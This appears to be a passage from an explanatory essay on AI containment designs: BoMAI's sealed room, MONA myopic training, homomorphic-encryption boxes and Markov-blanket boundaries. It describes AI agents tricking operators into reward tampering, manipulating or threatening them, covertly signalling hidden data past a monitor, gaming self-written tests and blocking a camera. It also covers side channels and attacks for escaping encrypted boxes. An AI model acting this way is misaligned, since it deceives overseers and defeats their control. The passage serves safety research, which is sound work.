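Influence can pass between the room and the outside world only between episodes. The agent's actions in episode 1 can therefore affect the outside world only after that episode's rewards are fixed. Later rewards don't count toward its score for episode 1, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no incentive to control the outside world. Once the door opens, the operator might copy the agent's code to another computer or give it control of a company, but neither would raise that score.

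This holds only if the walls keep influence from passing in either direction during the episode. If the operator could phone somebody who then changed the rewards, the path would reopen. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a physical boundary to support the topological one. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete shell with a Faraday cage. The computer is inside the wall of the inner shell, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either gap while the door is shut, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation.

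At least one solid support has to cross the gaps, and vibrations could travel along it. Cohen and colleagues would damp these vibrations and mask the rest with noise, which limits how much information the operator could send out to a chosen number of bits, but not to zero. They also considered neutrinos, which pass through almost anything, but a human body blocks only about one every few years. The room's causal influence on the outside world during an episode is therefore extremely weak, though not strictly absent. A signal would also help the agent only if it caused something outside that changed the rewards before the episode ended.

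### How tampering could still seem to pay

The graph describes the real room, but the agent plans with a world-model, a program that predicts the replies and rewards that follow each action. BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models and gives each a prior weight, its probability before any evidence. It updates these probabilities after every observation and plans each episode with the single most probable model.

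Cohen and colleagues found a loophole in this arrangement. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, which still exists after the door opens. One world-model might predict the reward that the operator enters, while another predicts the number that the cell will contain later. As long as nobody has altered the cell, the two models predict the same rewards, so the agent can't learn from experience which is right. But their predictions differ for a plan to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the cell.

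An invented example with ten steps, and so a maximum reward of 10, shows the difference:

| Plan | Value under the true model | Value under the mistaken model |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task honestly | 8 | 8 |
| Trick the operator into tampering later | 5 | 10 |

The tampering plan is really worth only 5, because the agent spends half the episode on persuasion. If p is the probability of the mistaken model, an agent that averaged over both models would value tampering at 5 + 5p, so it would tamper only if p were above 60%. BoMAI uses only the most probable model, so with these two candidates it would tamper if p were above 50%. The graph of the real room would still be correct, but the agent would be acting on the mistaken model's graph.

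### A penalty on memory

Since experience can't separate the two models, Cohen and colleagues changed the prior weights. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and divide its work into two phases. During an episode, the model reads the agent's actions and outputs replies and rewards, but it has only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

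β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Each additional cell therefore multiplies the weight by β.

The true model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, then compute between episodes what happened there, when its memory use is unrestricted. In the mistaken model, the rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving. Because the model must output those rewards during the episode, it has to simulate the later events within its ℓ cells.

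Suppose this takes 20 extra cells. The penalty then multiplies the mistaken model's weight by about 0.12 if β is 0.9, and by less than a millionth if β is 0.5. The stronger penalty may be necessary, because a model's weight also depends on other things, such as how simple its program is. If these gave the mistaken model a 1,000-fold advantage, it would still be about 120 times as probable as the true one with β at 0.9, but about 1,000 times less probable with β at 0.5.

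### The theorems

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. The reward that the operator enters is such a feature, but the later content of the memory cell is not. The safety proof relies on their Space Requirements Assumption: any non-benign model that predicts the results of the agent's actual behavior accurately enough uses more memory during an episode than μ, a perfectly accurate model of the true environment.

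From this they derive the Eventual Benignity theorem. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onward, always plan with a benign model. The proof has four steps:

1. The true environment is among the candidate models. An earlier theorem by Hutter then guarantees that the most probable model eventually predicts the results of the agent's behavior as accurately as desired.
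2. By the Space Requirements Assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory than μ.
3. Combine all models that use more memory than μ into one weighted mixture. If μ starts with more than c times the weight of this mixture, the probability that the mixture will keep overtaking it forever is less than 1/c. A smaller β makes c larger.
4. With probability greater than 1 − 1/c, the leading model is therefore eventually both accurate and no more memory-hungry than μ. By step 2, such a model must be benign.

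If c is 1,000, the chance of failure is below 0.1%. But c depends on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows, so designers can't use the theorem to choose β. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent will be safe.

A safe agent might still be useless, so Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about ability. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions. The probability of handing an episode to the mentor is

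min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much the agent expects to learn about the world and the mentor's behavior. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, which means that the agent needs the mentor less and less. They also prove that its expected reward per episode eventually stops falling short of the mentor's by any fixed margin.

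The design uses a person to explore because an agent that explored by itself might try anything. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a post about an early version of the design, Cohen explains that such an agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a "weird cheat code".

Cohen and colleagues call the result human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, since no person draws every possible conclusion from what they observe. But nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

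### Evidence for the memory assumption

The Space Requirements Assumption seems plausible, since simulating a room and its surroundings should take more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues tested a rough version of this idea with programs from a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that had performed above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest layer and task size by the number of variables describing the task. The network for a task with two variables was 20 units wide, and those for the two tasks with 24 variables were 400 and 1,600 units wide. The trend was uneven, since the network for a task with three variables was only eight units wide.

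This is weak support because the networks learned to choose actions rather than simulate their surroundings, and their widths partly reflect their programmers' habits. The assumption also concerns a narrower comparison, between one environment and a larger one that contains it, and Cohen and colleagues found no data for that comparison. They present the exercise only as proof that researchers can test the assumption.

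David Krueger raised a possible counterexample in the discussion of the 2019 version, which penalized computing time instead of memory. To predict what operators will type, a model may have to simulate their thoughts, including what they expect to happen after they leave. A mistaken model could reuse some of that simulation to predict the later state of the memory cell. Cohen replied that the operator wouldn't think of everything an accurate model has to compute about the outside world, so the mistaken model would still need extra computation. The same question applies to memory, and the leaderboard doesn't resolve it.

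### Objections from Dai and Christiano

Cohen offered prizes for criticism of the post, and the largest went to Wei Dai and Paul Christiano. Most of their objections also apply to the published version.

#### Convincing answers

Christiano objected that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a person, whether or not they are good. The published paper concedes that the agent has an incentive to be correct only as far as the operator can recognize a correct answer. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the agent answers "yes", the operator leaves and the agent gets no further reward, so it answers "no". Dai suggested giving a single reward for the whole episode, which would partly solve this problem.

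Cohen's main reply was that a wrong answer from an unambitious agent isn't a catastrophe, so people can learn by trial and error. A cancer researcher could take a proposal out of the room, test it, and come back better able to judge the next one. Operators could also use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal. Dai pointed out that the agent would choose this argument, too, to sound convincing. The operators would then need a reply to it and a reply to that reply, and the number of episodes could grow exponentially.

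The boundary itself causes the difficulty. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, BoMAI receives its rewards before anybody can test its answer outside the room. Because the locked door prevents the outside world from affecting the reward, no outside experiment can correct the reward.

#### Influence on the operator

The operator is a weak point of any oracle, and BoMAI still has an incentive to manipulate its operator because the path from its action through the operator's mind to the reward lies entirely within the room. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis or something similar would be the agent's best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. One commenter added that the agent would never solve a problem that was harder than manipulating its operator.

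Dai worried most about side effects. The agent might persuade the operator of a worldview that called for generous rewards, and the operator might then spread it outside. The agent would have no reason to cause or prevent that spread. Cohen answered that nothing in the design selects for outside effects, so an accidental catastrophe is unlikely. A second person could also watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation.

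Dai replied that repeated repairs would give the agent more chances to hit on a catastrophic form of manipulation. If each new form had an independent 1% chance of disastrous side effects, 50 rounds of repairs would carry a risk of about 40%.

The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would hardly be credible. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

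#### Safety only in the limit

Christiano thought that eventual safety was easier to prove than the paper suggested, and that the proof did not need the fix for the memory loophole. If the mistaken model leads the agent to tamper and the result differs from the true model's prediction, one of the two models loses probability. A wrong model can therefore cause trouble only a finite number of times, though the first time could be a disaster.

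Cohen replied that the repair was meant to avoid this kind of proof, in which the agent becomes safe by trying dangerous things and learning from them. Christiano still doubted that the repair covered everything that could cause the same problem as a memory cell.

Dai won the $120 prize for the most valuable comment by raising a stranger possibility. The shortest program that predicts the room accurately might simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve and work out what the operator will type. They could make correct predictions until their model was the most probable one, then make false ones to steer the agent. Replying to Christiano, who had raised a related problem, Cohen estimated perhaps a one in five chance that models of this kind would dominate at some stage, and conceded that this was very high. Cohen later replaced the prior twice, but the published theorem still allows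 any finite number of bad episodes.

Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before the theorem applies. Long before the agent knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it would learn, partly from the mentor's episodes, that rewards stop when the door opens. This is reassuring about plans to earn rewards outside, but less so about the memory loophole, in which tampering seems to change rewards the agent has already received.

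#### Competitiveness

Christiano also expected anyone who relied on BoMAI in a complicated world to fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. The algorithm needs a great deal of computing power because it compares every possible sequence of actions. With 50 yes-or-no choices in an episode, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences. Christiano bet that simulated people with the same computing power would do at least as well as BoMAI.

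Cohen answered that a practical version of BoMAI would use a faster search and that, apart from its unusual prior, BoMAI is an ordinary reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards). But researchers would have to check whether each shortcut preserved the safety result. Cohen's main worry was that an approximation might contain an optimizer with an objective of its own.

### From sealed rooms to ordinary training

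Developers already train language models and other agents by reinforcement learning without sealed rooms. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives for such systems. Designers mark the parts of the world that an agent should not use to achieve its goals, and the agent receives credit only for effects that don't pass through them. For the recommendation system that earns rewards for clicks, they would mark the user's opinions. Designers therefore have to know which paths to exclude.

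*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cuts the path at a point in time instead. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for undesired behavior through several steps, none of which would be enough alone. The usual remedy is to notice such behavior and change the reward, but that fails when people can't tell that anything is wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards of all later steps as well as its own. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, credits the action at step i only with

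immediate rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without observing its results. The agent can still learn to take steps toward a distant goal, but only steps that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same path criterion as in the sealed room. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, because the path from its action to its score ends there. In effect, the episode lasts one step and there is no room. The agent's actions can affect the outside world at any time, but training gives no credit for their effects on later rewards.

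MONA also has a counterpart to BoMAI's human-level result. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after the agent's action, an agent that optimizes perfectly does at least as well as the expert.

#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In each, both agents received the same rewards and differed only in how training credited those rewards to earlier actions.

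In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method.

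In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The ordinary agent learned to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher, whom the data marked for acceptance, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the agent warned that the same finances left little disposable income. Changing the nationality this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent's score hardly changed and was about the best possible without using nationality.

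The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that does the task as intended in five steps earns 0.95. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole might take 15 steps, but it would earn 1.85.

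*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results for neural networks from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent behaved as intended in 7.7% of cases, and in 91.5% it blocked the camera and scored twice. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases and never both blocked the camera and scored twice.

Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which they expected ordinary agents to collude and MONA agents to compete. The ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

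#### Approval can reopen the path

MONA's protection depends on keeping later outcomes out of the approval. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the loan agent's summary to a frozen copy of a model, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The trained agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the causal graph, the new approval added an arrow from the later outcome to the current score.

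The arrow can also return in a less obvious way. An overseer might ask a prediction market how useful a summary will be. If the traders noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer an overseer who predicts the value of an action without watching what follows. An overseer who waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

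In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from calculations based on the intended behavior, which real overseers won't have. Heath replaced these calculations with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of cheating, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
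|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has few opportunities to cheat. Longer training might teach it to do the task or to block the camera.

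#### What a single step can do

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the agent could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about a single action, much as BoMAI could mislead its operator within an episode. For longer schemes, MONA removes only the incentive that training provides, so a network might still arrive by chance at a scheme whose every step looks good, or pursue one because of goals it acquired in some other way.

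MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could still usually detect and correct.

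Designers also have to decide how much an agent may do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For a weak agent, a step may be a long piece of work. For a strongly superhuman agent, they expect the limit to be severe, but they don't know how small the step would have to be.

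## Running the machine under encryption

The sealed room needs two concrete shells, two vacuums and a Faraday cage because a running computer gives off heat, vibrations and radio waves that might carry a message. In 2010, Paul Christiano, one of that design's critics, had suggested another way to deal with such leaks in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. The computer still leaks, but it works only on encrypted data, so no one can interpret the leaks without the key.

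### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. A toy version needs only school arithmetic. Let the secret key be 10,007. To encrypt a digit, take a large multiple of the key, add a small multiple of ten as random "noise", and then add the digit:

- 3 becomes 52 × 10,007 + 20 + 3 = 520,387
- 4 becomes 38 × 10,007 + 50 + 4 = 380,320

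The key holder decrypts a number by dividing it by the key and reading the last digit of the remainder. Somebody without the key can add the two encrypted numbers and get 900,707 without seeing the original digits or their sum. The key holder then divides this by the key, 10,007, finds a remainder of 77, and reads off 7, which is 3 + 4.

Multiplication also works at first. The product of the two encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 23 × 54 = 1,242, which ends in 2, just as 3 × 4 = 12 does. But the noise has grown. After another multiplication by the encrypted 4, the remainder should be 67,068, but this is larger than the key, so the division leaves 7,026. The key holder therefore reads 6 instead of 8, the last digit of 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

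Real schemes use much larger numbers and different mathematics, but noise limits them in the same way. The limit matters because a computer that can add and multiply bits indefinitely can emulate any logic circuit, and so run any program. Buterin's *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* shows how to write logical operations as arithmetic. For two bits x and y, xy is 1 when both are 1, and x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one of them is.

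Until 2009 nobody knew whether a scheme without this limit could exist. Craig Gentry then built one, using a step called bootstrapping. The computer receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation. This produces a new encryption of the same data with less noise, so the computer can continue computing.

### How the box works

Christiano imagines a self-improving AI called Hal. Its makers don't trust it, but they think it could design a "friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably does what people would want. The procedure has five steps:

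1. The developers create two keys. The public key lets a computer encrypt data and calculate with it. The private key decrypts, and its holder keeps it well away from the computer that will run Hal.
2. The developers encrypt Hal's program and the information it needs about the world. The host computer runs the encrypted program.
3. Hal writes the code of a proposed friendly AI to an encrypted output. The developers then destroy Hal.
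4. The host runs a checking program, the arbiter, on the encrypted code. This produces one encrypted bit, which means pass or fail, and the key holder decrypts only that bit.
5. If the code fails, nobody reads it. If it passes, the host runs the new AI, still under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only what that AI outputs.

The security argument is that if Hal's thoughts detectably changed the host's heat or radio emissions, an observer could distinguish an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program. Good encryption makes it infeasible to tell two encrypted messages apart, so this observer would have broken the encryption.

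The same reasoning deals with several channels that troubled Lampson and later designers. The host can't read the data, so it can't skip work that the data makes unnecessary. It performs the same operations in the same order whatever Hal is thinking. Hal therefore can't signal through processor load or response time, or flip bits in memory by choosing to access neighboring rows. The argument also covers undiscovered physical effects, as long as they can't solve the underlying mathematical problem faster than a computer could.

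Under encryption, the causal graph still has an arrow from Hal to the host. A different thought in Hal produces different encrypted numbers, and those numbers affect the host's voltages. But nobody without the key has a feasible way to use this path.

### What the designers still have to trust

Airlock works only if its hardware is trustworthy. To keep Hal's thoughts secret, the designers in Christiano's proposal rely on a certain mathematical problem being hard, so they don't have to trust the host's hardware or the staff who run it.

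Someone must eventually decrypt the output, so the key, the machine that uses it and the person who holds it all remain in the trusted base. Christiano points out that a computer may leak traces of the private key as radiation while using it. He suggests doing those calculations on a quantum computer or "shredding" the key so that it can decrypt only a legitimate answer. Shredding would require a new cryptographic tool. One commenter raised the simpler problem that a key holder who is curious about a failed answer can decrypt it anyway. Developers could divide the key among several people, much as Guillotine divides authority among seven administrators.

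Software is another weak point. Zellic's *The security and pitfalls of fully homomorphic encryption* describes practical attacks that recover the secret key from several established homomorphic encryption libraries, if the attacker has slightly more power than the usual security definition allows.

Christiano considers the arbiter the weakest part of the plan. It must never pass a bad program, because Hal may be searching for programs the arbiter misjudges. If the arbiter mistakenly passed one bad program in a billion and Hal could try a trillion, about a thousand would pass.

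Yudkowsky objected that such an arbiter would come too late to be useful. He thought researchers who could verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence would very likely already know how to build a safe one themselves. Christiano replied that the arbiter need not judge every possible program, because Hal would have to supply a proof along with the code, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Christiano is right about proofs, but researchers would still face the harder task of defining "friendly" mathematically.

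The box has more modest uses that avoid this difficulty. If a problem has a single correct answer that a program can check, such as the prime factors of a large number, Hal can only choose whether to give it. If several answers would pass, Hal can also convey a little information by choosing among them, as the low-bandwidth oracle can. A free-form answer that passes the check is as dangerous to its reader as an answer from any other oracle.

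Hal can also refuse to answer. Another commenter thought this might be its best strategy, since the developers would probably try again with a similar machine and more computing power. They would struggle to learn why the first attempt failed, because the encryption hides Hal's reasoning from them too. Tripwires and monitors for suspicious thoughts could run under the encryption, but each decrypted alarm is another message from the box.

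### How slow it is

Encrypted computation is slow mainly because of the noise. *DARPA Launches DPRIVE*, a 2020 Homeland Security Today article about a US military research program to speed up encrypted processing, explains that bootstrapping controls the noise but adds a massive amount of computation. Encrypted data also takes up more space, as in the toy example, where one digit became six.

The slowdown varies with the scheme, the program and the hardware. An encrypted neural network from 2019 took 1.8 seconds to classify an image of a handwritten digit, while an ordinary laptop can do this in about a millisecond without encryption. That is a factor of roughly 2,000 for a tiny network. Rough estimates for a confined AI range from a hundredfold to a millionfold:

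| Slowdown | An answer that normally takes 10 seconds | A job that normally takes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 minutes | 100 days |
| 2,000 | 5.6 hours | 5.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 116 days | 2,700 years |

If encryption slowed computation a hundredfold, the low end of the range, a laboratory could put a few important questions to a large model. Training one this way would be impractical, since a three-month run would take 25 years. Developers would probably train the model unencrypted and encrypt it afterward, so encryption would offer no protection during training.

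### Whether the mathematics would hold

Most homomorphic schemes hide the secret in a long list of equations, each with a small random error. A computer could solve the equations by ordinary algebra if not for the errors, which turn the task into a hard problem called learning with errors (LWE). LWE is closely related to finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid that may have hundreds of dimensions.

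A system of 1,024 equations in 1,024 unknowns has about a million coefficients. Designers often use a structured version called ring-LWE, which saves space and speeds up encryption by generating all of these coefficients from only 1,024 numbers. Module-LWE builds its table of coefficients from several such blocks. This structure may also help an attacker. Leporati, Rovida and van Woerden (2025) state that all the current reference schemes for homomorphic encryption use ring-LWE.

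*Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, reports that a quantum attack can exploit the structure usually chosen for Gentry's original system and break the system in polynomial time. Daniel J. Bernstein, who writes the blog and has long criticized relying on lattices alone, notes that the attack's speed depends on a well-supported conjecture in number theory. A box built on that system in 2010 would therefore not be safe from a large quantum computer. Later schemes use other lattice problems, to which this attack does not directly apply.

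#### The results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results it found using unreleased Claude models. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time.

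"Quasi-polynomial" describes how fast the number of steps in an attack grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one attack takes 2^(n/10) steps on a problem of size n, and another takes 2^((log₂ n)²). At n = 1,024 they take similar numbers of steps, about 2¹⁰² and 2¹⁰⁰. At n = 4,096 the first takes about 2⁴¹⁰ steps and the second only 2¹⁴⁴. If a quasi-polynomial attack exists, making the problem bigger adds much less security than designers had counted on.

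The real algorithm has such a large initial overhead that it performs worse than older attacks at the sizes people use. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two structured-lattice standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The US standards agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on December 3, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

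Those verdicts cover only NIST's standards. The most direct assessment of homomorphic encryption comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that he counts the efficient homomorphic schemes BFV and CKKS among those affected, because they rely on ring-LWE. The GSW scheme can run on plain LWE, which the attack doesn't affect, but it is very inefficient. So the result weakens the theoretical case for the schemes a box would most likely use, without providing a practical way to break them.

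The new attack may threaten homomorphic schemes more than the NIST standards. IT-Administrator explains that the attack becomes more effective as each structured block gets larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks to increase security, whereas homomorphic schemes commonly use a single block of size in the thousands or tens of thousands. Estimates of how hard ML-KEM is to attack therefore can't be applied directly to homomorphic schemes.

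IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and are only slightly faster than exponential. They build on OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

#### An attacker inside the box

Cryptographers usually judge a problem hard because capable people have tried for years to solve it and failed. That is weaker evidence when the encryption is supposed to contain a machine that is better at mathematics than those people. Claude's result shows that an AI can already find attacks on lattice problems that specialists had missed.

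Still, Hal could not escape just by solving the problem. It would also have to predict how its thoughts changed the encrypted numbers, which it doesn't see, and find something outside that reacted to those changes. Theft is a more straightforward danger, because anyone who copied the encrypted machine could store it until a better attack appeared and then decrypt a working Hal. Biometric Update describes the same tactic, "harvest now, decrypt later", as a threat to stolen identity data. Destroying Hal, as Christiano's third step requires, protects against this only if nobody has made a copy.

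Unstructured lattices look like the safer foundation. CIRG regards Anthropic's other findings as meaningful evidence for their security, and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has more confidence in them and less in structured ones. Some doubt remains, however. Bernstein's blog cites a 2010 proposal to use 256-dimensional lattices, which were supposed to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Improved attacks have since reduced that number greatly, and designers have moved to much larger lattices.

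Designers who use bootstrapping must also assume that the host learns nothing from its copy of the private key, which is encrypted under the matching public key. The review paper *SoK* warns that researchers have not systematically tested such "circular security" assumptions, and that some related ones were broken soon after they were published.

For ordinary encryption, CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break both. A box could do this by running one encrypted computation inside another, but the slowdowns would multiply, so two layers that each slowed the computation by a factor of 1,000 would together slow it by a factor of a million. The layers would also be hard to make independent, because every proposed standard for fully homomorphic encryption relies on lattices, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research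 database.

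## Markov blankets: drawing the boundary around people

Encryption, shielding and sealed rooms put a boundary around the machine. Another approach is to identify the boundaries people already have, such as their skin and senses, and forbid the machine to cross them. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) defines such boundaries mathematically. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed putting them into formal specifications, which are requirements precise enough for a computer to check.

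A rule of this kind might need little knowledge of what people want. Groups that disagree about nearly everything else still object when somebody poisons them or invades their homes. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Critch's aim of treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Cells and countries also have boundaries, which can be described in terms of information and causation. Critch therefore suspects that many kinds of living systems tend to develop norms of respect for boundaries, but calls this speculation.

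### Four parts of the world

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside statistically independent of what lies outside. If V is the inside, E the outside and B the blanket, then

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) × P(E | B)

Suppose a heater turns on whenever an outdoor sensor reads below 10 degrees. Someone who knows the reading learns nothing more about the heater by feeling the cold outside, so the reading is a Markov blanket between the heater and the weather.

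People change over time, so Critch describes the world as a sequence of states, each of which depends only on the one before. Every state has four parts, which together cover the whole world without overlap:

- The interior, or "viscera" (V), includes a person's organs and thoughts.
- The active boundary (A) consists of the features that the interior mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
- The passive boundary (P) consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the eyes.
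- The environment (E) is everything else.

In the ideal case, the environment affects the interior only through the passive boundary, and the interior affects the environment only through the active one. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives the example of light, which affects a person's brain only through signals from the eyes. In the other direction, people can't read minds, so they learn somebody's thoughts from what that person says and does.

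Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, liked Critch's definition but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. When two people shake hands, for example, each moves the other's arm. Critch suggested using the Shapley value to assign each feature to the side that controls it more. The Shapley value is a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant still found the strict division too approximate.

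### Measuring what gets through

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much information bypasses it. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a sender can achieve. If an observer already knows Z, the mutual information between X and Y is

Mut(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

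where H is uncertainty in bits. Critch then defines infiltration and exfiltration as

Infil(φ) := Aggₜ Mutᵩ((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfil(φ) := Aggₜ Mutᵩ((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Mutᵩ is the mutual information under that distribution. Agg combines the values for all steps from t = 0 onward into one number, such as their average or maximum.

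Infiltration measures how much the environment helps to predict a person's next thoughts and actions, given the person's current interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration measures how much the interior helps to predict what happens outside, given the actions, perceptions and environment. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

The same formulas apply to a confined machine. Its exfiltration is the information that leaves without passing through its permitted outputs, including information leaked through Lampson's covert channels. Earlier designs are meant to reduce the machine's exfiltration, while the new proposals are meant to keep the machine from increasing infiltration into people. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human blanket, and connects exfiltration with privacy.

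### One bit, kind or lethal

Suppose a person has a radio implant in the brain. At one step, a transmitter outside the person holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, independent of the person's state. At the next step, the implant holds a copy of that bit. An observer who knew everything about the person at the first step would have one bit of uncertainty about the copy, and none after also looking at the transmitter. Infiltration in that step is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

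If the implant miscopies the signal 10% of the time, an observer who has seen the transmitter still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and infiltration falls to 0.531 bits. If the person sees the signal on a lamp, infiltration is zero. The signal then reaches the brain through the eyes, so an observer who knows the state of the eyes can't predict what the brain does next any better by also looking at the lamp.

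The implant could be built in two versions. A 1 plays a kind word in the first and stops the person's heart in the second, while a 0 does nothing in either. Infiltration is one bit in both cases, because mutual information depends on how likely the signals are and how reliably they arrive, not on what they do.

It can even rank the two the wrong way round:

| Signal | Chance that it is sent | Infiltration |
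|---|---|---|
| Kind word through the implant | 50% | 1 bit |
| Lethal signal through the implant | 50% | 1 bit |
| Lethal signal through the implant | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| Lethal signal through the implant | 100% | 0 bits |
| Spoken lie that the ice on a lake is safe | 50% | 0 bits |

A lethal signal that is certain to arrive scores zero because there was no uncertainty about it. A lie may lead the listener to drown, but it also scores zero because it enters through the ears, which are part of the blanket.

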